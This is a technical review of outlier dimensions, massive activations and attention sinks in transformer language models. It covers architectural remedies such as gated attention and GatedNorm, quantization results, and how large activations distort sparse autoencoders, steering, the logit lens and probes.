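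An outlier doesn't have to lie on a coordinate axis to act as a rescaling factor, because the matrix after the normalization could ignore any direction. But a separate gain can suppress an axis by changing a single number, whereas suppressing another direction takes coordinated changes to a whole matrix. This may be one reason why the outlier ends up on an axis in models with separate gains.

An attention sink does the same through softmax. It takes weight from the other tokens, and since its value vector is usually small, the head's output shrinks. The small value vector has the same role as the small gain in RMSNorm.

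### Gated attention

If sinks exist to shrink a head's output, a more direct way of shrinking it should make them unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the output y of each head by a gate:

y′ = y ⊙ sigmoid(Wx)

The vector x is the normalized stream at the current position, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so a gate value of 0.1 cuts an entry to a tenth. Bondarenko and colleagues had used a similar gate in small models. The new tests used models with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active, trained on 400 billion tokens. The table lists the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

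| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One for each entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One for each head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Learned constants, the same for all text | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| One for each entry, kept between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |

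The gate must be able to approach zero to reduce the sinks and the large activations, which hardly changed when it could not fall below 0.5. Perplexity still improved, so part of the gate's benefit does not come from reducing sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute that part to the nonlinearity the gate adds between a head's value and output matrices, which otherwise combine into a single linear map.

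Gating the value vectors cut the largest activations by a factor of eight but reduced attention to the first token by only about a third. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also finds that a first-token attention sink can exist without outlier activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested what information the gate needs, using the same 7-billion-parameter setup as in their normalization experiments.

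| Gate | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| From the current stream, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| From the current stream, one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Learned constant for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| From the token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| From the token's initial vector | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

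The sinks nearly disappear only when the gate depends on the current residual stream and differs between heads. A token's position and initial vector carry no information about the preceding text, so a gate based on them can't reflect whether a head has anything useful to add. The result supports the view that a sink is a makeshift gate that switches individual heads on and off according to context.

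Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, compared the attention output before and after the gate in a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters, to see whether the gate shrinks the sink specifically or the whole output. The gate removed about 95% of the squared size both from patterns across tokens that matched the sink and from patterns that did not. After they standardized each coordinate, the matching patterns kept 74% of their variance and the others kept 94.5%. So the gate mostly shrinks the whole output, with a smaller effect specific to the sink.

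### Capping values and moving them

Gated attention does not remove outlier dimensions. Qiu, Huang and colleagues tested whether these dimensions matter by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens, with various limits on the outliers and substitutes for them.

| Change | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
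| Values capped at 100 or at 10 | – | Diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Capping values in the residual stream at 100 ruined training with ordinary attention, but with gated attention even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. The ordinary model evidently relies on large values mainly for attention. Capping is a harsh test, because a standard capping function also blocks the gradient through any value it caps. Qiu, Huang and colleagues conclude from the 0.003 increase that outlier dimensions contribute meaningfully to performance. The evidence for this is limited, since the increase is only a 0.3% rise in perplexity and the paper gives one result for each setting.

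PreAffine moves the outlier from the stream into a parameter by multiplying each coordinate by a learned number before RMSNorm computes the RMS. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, one of these multipliers reached 7.19, so a value of 14 in the stream counts as about 100 in the RMS. RMSNorm's usual gain for that coordinate was only 0.06, which again suppressed the large value after it had raised the RMS.

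GatedNorm replaces the outlier with a gate. After each normalization, with y for the normalized vector, it computes

y′ = y ⊙ sigmoid(W_up · SiLU(W_down · y))

W_down reduces the vector to 16 numbers and W_up expands it again, which keeps the gate small. With GatedNorm, the outlier dimension in the 24.6-billion-parameter model was much weaker, and the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73.

A version of GatedNorm with a single gate for the whole vector reduced the outliers about as much as the full GatedNorm but barely improved performance. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because a single gate can do little except rescale the vector. It also suggests that the full GatedNorm lowers loss by controlling individual coordinates, which outliers don't do.

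Rescaling may also explain part of SwiGLU's advantage over older feed-forward designs. Replacing SwiGLU's SiLU with a sigmoid, which can't exceed 1, cut the peak activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. With gated attention and GatedNorm, the sigmoid version did slightly better than SwiGLU, with a loss of 1.948 against 1.951. SwiGLU's ability to write very large values seems to stop helping once a model can rescale by other means.

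### Four-bit arithmetic

Qiu, Huang and colleagues also quantized the weights and activations of three 24.6-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks. The 4-bit models use SmoothQuant, a method that moves part of each coordinate's scale from the activations into the weights.

| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 52.7 | 51.2 | 1.5 |
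| Gated attention and PreAffine | 53.0 | 50.2 | 2.8 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 54.8 | 53.6 | 1.2 |

The model with GatedNorm scored highest at 4 bits, mainly because it already scored highest before quantization. Quantization lowered its score by only 0.3 points less than with gated attention alone. One mathematics benchmark, which rose from 53.9 to 62.7, accounts for about 0.8 points of the GatedNorm model's 2.1-point lead at 16 bits.

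PreAffine lost the most, although its peak activation in the stream was about half that of the model with gated attention alone. The stream is normalized and multiplied by gains before it reaches the matrices that read it, so a smaller peak in the stream does not necessarily make their inputs easier to quantize. Vlassis and colleagues' comparison of optimizers likewise found that outlier size was a poor predictor of quantization damage.

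### Two results for DynamicTanh

DynamicTanh computes g · tanh(αh) + b for each coordinate separately, so an outlier cannot rescale the other coordinates. If rescaling is essential, models with DynamicTanh should be worse. In the 2-billion-parameter model, DynamicTanh raised the loss by 0.252, from 1.964 to 2.216, which is 29% higher perplexity. (The paper gives the increase as 0.259, but that is the gap to the model with gated attention.) In the 7-billion-parameter experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, however, DynamicTanh did not harm perplexity.

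| | Qiu, Huang and colleagues | Sun, Canziani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 7 billion |
| Layers and width | 28 and 2,048 | 32 and 4,096 |
| Training tokens | 120 billion | 100 billion reported, 10 billion from the listed settings |
| Learning rate with RMSNorm | 0.0043 | 0.0003 |
| Learning rate with DynamicTanh | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

The learning rate is the most likely explanation. In the 2-billion-parameter setup, DynamicTanh converged only at 0.0005, the lowest of the four rates tried, while the RMSNorm model trained at more than eight times that rate. The gap in loss therefore reflects both the normalization and the much lower learning rate. In the 7-billion-parameter setup, both models used a rate at which DynamicTanh could train. A higher rate would not have helped the RMSNorm model much, because its perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 at rates from 0.0003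 to 0.0012.

The results of adding gates to the DynamicTanh model fit this explanation. Gated attention let the model train well at a learning rate of 0.002 and cut its loss to 2.041. Adding another gate after each tanh reduced the loss to 1.969, which is 0.018 above the loss of the RMSNorm model with equivalent gates. Qiu, Wang and colleagues also found that gates make training more stable at high learning rates. At a rate of 0.008, their 48-layer model with ordinary attention diverged during a one-trillion-token run, while the gated version trained normally.

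Rescaling may thus be necessary for fast, stable training but not for a good model at a low learning rate. The paper doesn't include an RMSNorm run at 0.0005 in the 2-billion-parameter setup, which would show how much of the gap is due to the learning rate. Differences in training data could also matter, but Qiu, Huang and colleagues do not name their data, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a public collection of web text. If the 7-billion-parameter runs really covered only 10 billion tokens, they may have been too short for a gap to appear. The starting value of α, which determines how soon the tanh levels off, could also differ.

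### A second residual channel

Outliers might instead arise because one stream has to serve both as working memory and as storage for the final answer. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula tests this with a two-part stream called Ledger Residuals. Blocks can write to the scratch stream D and erase from it. After each block, the model adds a share of D to a prediction stream C:

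C_next = C + c · P(D)

The gate c lies between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map that starts as the identity. The model can add to C but not overwrite it, and by the end of training it predicts from C alone.

The table gives results for models with 290 million parameters. "Size ratio" is the average size of the largest coordinate divided by that of the median coordinate. "First-token ratio" is the dominant coordinate's size on the first token divided by its average over all tokens.

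| Stream | Size ratio | First-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Ordinary, with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Ledger, scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Ledger, prediction stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Ledger, prediction stream, stronger penalty on additions | 6.3 | 4.69 |

All the models had similar perplexities, between 55.4 and 57.7. The prediction stream's outlier was smaller than the ordinary transformer's, but it was concentrated on the first token. A stronger penalty on adding to C concentrated it further. Vemula concludes that a model rebuilds massive activations in whichever stream it uses for prediction, so they probably serve a function.

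The evidence that the model rebuilds the outlier is weak. The prediction stream is a weighted sum of versions of the scratch stream, and coordinate 22 dominates both, so the outlier may carry over from the scratch stream. In the ordinary transformer, the dominant coordinate is no larger on the first token than elsewhere, so it is an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation. Vemula also trained only one model per setting.

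The experiment does show that a separate prediction stream doesn't remove outliers. The rescaling hypothesis predicts this, because the blocks still use RMSNorm and softmax and have no other way to rescale. An additional softmax may make outliers larger. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports stronger sinks and larger outliers in Llama 3.2 1B when each layer uses a softmax to weight the outputs of earlier layers.

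### What the substitutes cost

A model needs a sink unless it has another way to leave a head idle. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a softmax model needs a strong sink to achieve a low loss on a task in which a head must respond only at a trigger token. In its experiments, a model with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, was about as accurate as the softmax model and had no sink.

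Gated attention meets this need while adding less than 2% to a large language model's running time. The version with one gate per head adds 1.6 million parameters to a 15-billion-parameter model. The learned score in GPT-OSS adds even fewer, one per head, but researchers disagree about whether it removes massive activations.

Replacing outlier dimensions with GatedNorm adds 3.7 million parameters to the 2-billion-parameter model, about 0.2% of the total, although the paper reports 2%. It slows that model by about 5% and the 24.6-billion-parameter one by less than 3%. The main obstacle to using GatedNorm in existing models is the lack of evidence that it can be added after training, since Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained with the gates from the start.

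## Effects on interpretability measurements

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations to learn how it represents and uses information. Most of their tools are sensitive to the size of those activations, so a few large values can distort a result, as they do with cosine similarity. The kind of distortion depends on the tool.

### Old content in a growing stream

If a block writes a vector of length 5 into a stream of length 100 that grows by 5% per layer, the stream's length thirty layers later is 100 × 1.05³⁰, or about 432. The vector drops from 5% of the stream's length to about 1%, unless later blocks write it again. Turner therefore suggested that blocks might rely mainly on recent layers, and defined a model's effective layer horizon as the smallest k for which restricting every block to the outputs of the previous k layers doesn't noticeably change the model's behaviour.

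Joseph Miller tested how far back blocks in GPT-2 XL depend on earlier layers by hiding older outputs from each block. When blocks could read only the most recent layers, the loss was nearly 9, compared with 3.14 for the intact model. The loss fell fastest as the number of readable layers grew from 10 to 25. GPT-2 small seemed too shallow to have a horizon beyond which older outputs matter little.

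Turner pointed out a confounder in the experiment. A horizon of k layers doesn't affect the first k layers, because they have no older outputs to lose. At a horizon of 25, more than half of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers run normally, so the loss would approach its usual value even if old content mattered as much as new. Short horizons also hide the huge vector that forms on the end-of-text token in the early layers, so some of the damage may come from broken attention sinks.

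As with rogue dimensions, a component's influence does not depend on its relative size alone, so one with 1% of the stream's length can matter more than a much longer one. At 4.5% growth per layer, the relative size of an earlier stream also declines gradually, with no sharp cutoff. The stream from 25 layers earlier is still a third as long as the current one.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis subtracts the average vector and finds the directions with the most variance. An outlier dimension with a constant value therefore has no effect on the result, but a massive activation can dominate it. If one token in 128 has a norm of 1,750 and the others have norms of 40 in unrelated directions, that one token accounts for about 94% of the variance.

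*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measures the first component's share of the variance in the middle layers of several models.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position and special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

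In GPT-2 and Llama, the dominant direction comes almost entirely from one token per text. In Pythia and Qwen, the direction remains even without that token, so dropping the first token is not always enough to remove it.

### How autoencoder suites handle scale

Training a sparse autoencoder minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² between a vector x and its reconstruction x̂, a weighted sum of a few learned directions, or features. An error of 1% of the vector's norm adds 0.16 to the loss for a token of norm 40 and 306 for a token of norm 1,750, about 1,900 times as much. When an autoencoder is trained on several layers, the layers with the longest vectors likewise get the most weight in the loss.

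*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) presented a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers divided all activations from a given site by one number so that their mean squared norm was 1. Norms varied by orders of magnitude between sites, and the common scale let the researchers reuse training settings. Dividing by a single number can't even out differences between tokens, but the researchers also left out start, end and padding tokens. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept this scaling and applied it to each layer separately in autoencoders that span several layers.

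*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that Alibaba's researchers filtered out activations with extremely large norms, which occurred most often on the first token in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a single autoencoder for a mixture of layers. The autoencoder normalizes every token's vector and divides each error by the normalized vector's squared length, so that no token or layer dominates.

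Delisle and Tan compared several of these treatments on Qwen2.5 7B. The errors below are fractions of the variance outside the first principal component, and a value above 1 is worse than always predicting the average. Whitening rescales the principal components so that their variances are more nearly equal.

| Treatment | Error, all tokens | Error, ordinary tokens | Model's loss with reconstructions |
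|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.28 | 2.50 |
| First component stored separately | 0.20 | 0.24 | 2.47 |
| Whitening | 0.20 | 0.23 | 2.46 |
| Each token normalized | 0.47 | – | 2.66 |
| Extreme tokens left out of training | 253 | 0.34 | 2.87 |

An autoencoder trained without the extreme tokens reconstructs them very poorly, so anyone who inserts its reconstructions into a model should skip those tokens. Excluding them from training also made the reconstruction of ordinary tokens worse in Qwen but slightly better in GPT-2, so the best treatment depends on the model. Normalizing each token made little difference in GPT-2.

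The norm also affects which features activate. A standard autoencoder scores a feature by its dot product with the input, which doubles when the input doubles. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced the dot product with the cosine similarity multiplied by a learned power of the norm. With this change, the best single feature's accuracy at recognizing labelled concepts in Qwen3 8B rose from 66.7% to 81.3%, while the variance explained stayed at 77%.

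They attribute the gain to features that had previously responded to norm alone. As part of their evidence, they report that the standard autoencoder's reconstructions were 9.5 times too long on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. That is hard to reconcile with 77% of variance explained, unless the two figures come from different tokens.

### A good score and unstable features

Even a score that looks excellent can hide a poor reconstruction. With w for the first component's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction splits into two parts:

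total error = w · (error on the first component) + (1 − w) · (error on the rest)

The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained reproduced the first principal component almost perfectly, so nearly all the variance they failed to explain lay outside it. In Qwen2.5 7B, where only about 0.1% of the variance is outside the first component, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that component.

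Published suites vary in how much the total error understates the error outside the first component. The error outside the first component was typically only a few per cent larger than the total error in Gemma Scope, about twice as large in Gemma Scope 2, and about 99 times as large in Qwen-Scope when all tokens were included. In early and middle layers, this last gap almost disappeared after Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens with extreme norms, which is about one token per 128-token text, presumably the first.

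The dominant component also distorts rankings of features by importance. Researchers often measure a feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the model's loss rises. In five models where the first component held at least 93% of the variance, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in an autoencoder trained from another random seed. Of 50 features chosen at random, 19 to 27 had no close match.

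This happens because many combinations of features can produce the same large vector. An autoencoder can build (10, 0) from one feature along the first axis, or from the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with weights of 6.25 each, whose vertical parts cancel. Zeroing the first of these two features leaves (5, −3.75), which adds a vertical error. Delisle and Tan found that removing only the parts of features outside the first component reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. Most of the measured importance therefore came from broken cancellation rather than from losing the large component.

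Top-k autoencoders limit how many features are active, which favours neither solution. Penalizing the sum of the weights favours the single aligned feature, because its sum is 10 and the other solution's is 12.5. In GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred between seeds from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. Removing the first component before training and adding it back afterwards also made the top features much more stable.

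### One steering coefficient, several strengths

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the residual stream. Like a block's output, the added vector changes the stream's direction less when the stream's norm is larger, so the same α can overwhelm the stream at one layer and have a negligible effect at another.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by making the added vector's length a fraction of each token's own norm. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, keeps the ordinary coefficient but also reports a relative strength:

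η = |α| · m / r

Here r is the average norm of the unsteered stream, and m is the average length of the steering vectors at that layer. Raj rescales each vector to length m. In four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, η had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the increase in loss on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose by 6.6% on average, even though Raj had chosen coefficients that limited the damage on three other benchmarks. The correlation supports reporting η, but does not show that η predicts damage better than α.

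Massive activations complicate both methods. Adding one token of norm 1,750 to 99 tokens of norm 42 raises the average norm from 42 to 59, so a median would describe ordinary tokens better. Scaling by each token's own norm changes the first token's direction as much as any other token's, which might disturb the attention sink, whereas a fixed vector of ordinary size would barely change that token's direction.

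Adding a steering vector changes the norm of the residual stream as well as its direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* separates the two effects in seven models. Classifiers for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity worked about as well on normalized vectors as on the originals, while classifiers that used only the norm were close to chance. But the norm did affect the quality of the text. At the strongest steering, lengthening the stream vector by 20% without changing its direction cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8. Later blocks normalize their input, so the extra length can only matter by reducing how much their outputs change the stream's direction when they are added to it.

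### The logit lens and probes

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which token the model would predict next if it stopped there. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) normalizes the stream first, whereas *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives a formula that multiplies the raw stream by the prediction matrix.

Without normalization, norm growth can look like increasing confidence. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, softmax gives the higher-scoring token 73% of their combined probability. If the stream becomes 4.9 times as long, as in GPT-2 XL, but keeps its direction, the difference becomes 4.9 and the share rises to 99%. Leaving out the final normalization's gains can also change the tokens' ranking, because the outlier coordinates that those gains would shrink have more influence on the scores.

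Even after normalization, a coordinate dominates the lens if it is still large and its prediction weights differ widely between tokens. Macocco and colleagues found such coordinates in the last layer, where they favour common words. Most of them were not outliers in earlier layers, so the lens may not show this preference there.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) addresses such mismatches by training a separate linear map and offset for each layer. It reports a bias of 4 to 5 bits for the ordinary lens at most layers, and much better predictions with the trained maps. However, in a small test with one seed and 100 prompts, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that switching to tuned lenses did not significantly change its results.

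Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to test what information the activations contain. Training usually penalizes the squared size of the probe's weights. The weight on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 40 can be a fortieth the size of the weight on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 and have the same effect, so its penalty is 1,600 times smaller. *Grounding Probes* (2026) notes that high-variance coordinates therefore escape most of the penalty whether or not they are useful.

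The usual remedy is to standardize each coordinate, as *Structured but Silent* (2026) does using statistics from the training data alone. The first token can distort this too. If a coordinate is 1,500 on 1% of tokens and within a few units of zero on the rest, its standard deviation is about 150, and dividing by it reduces an ordinary value of 4 to less than 0.03. Both papers exclude the first token, since one uses only the last token of the prompt and the other uses only tokens in the response.

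### Checks before interpreting a large value

- **Report norms by layer.** A median and a range for each layer show whether a result might depend on scale. In Pythia 1.4B, only 8% of the top 50 autoencoder features recurred between seeds at layer 12, where the first component held 93% of the variance. At the last layer, where it held 11%, 96% of them recurred.
- **Separate the first token, and state whether the input has a start token.** Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 2 models only when the input included one. In Llama 3.1 8B, dropping the first position brings the first component's share down to 3% with a start token, but only to 91% without one.
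- **Compare results with and without the outlier coordinates or leading components.** In Pythia 160M, removing one component raised the share of top features that recurred from 4% to 86%, and removing 50 gave 84%. Removing the same number of random directions provides a control. If the altered vectors go back into the model, averages are safer replacements than zeros.
- **Test a causal effect before calling a large direction important.** Naihin and Stambler found that swapping two tokens' directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their norms. The replacement values should be realistic. In GPT-2, about 5% of the top features recurred when Delisle and Tan ranked them by setting each to zero, but 83% did when they used other values that the feature takes when active. They also tested whether changing five top-ranked features could switch a model's choice between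 "is" and "are" without side effects. In Pythia 1.4B this never worked with the original ranking, but it worked 32% of the time after they excluded features aligned with the first component.
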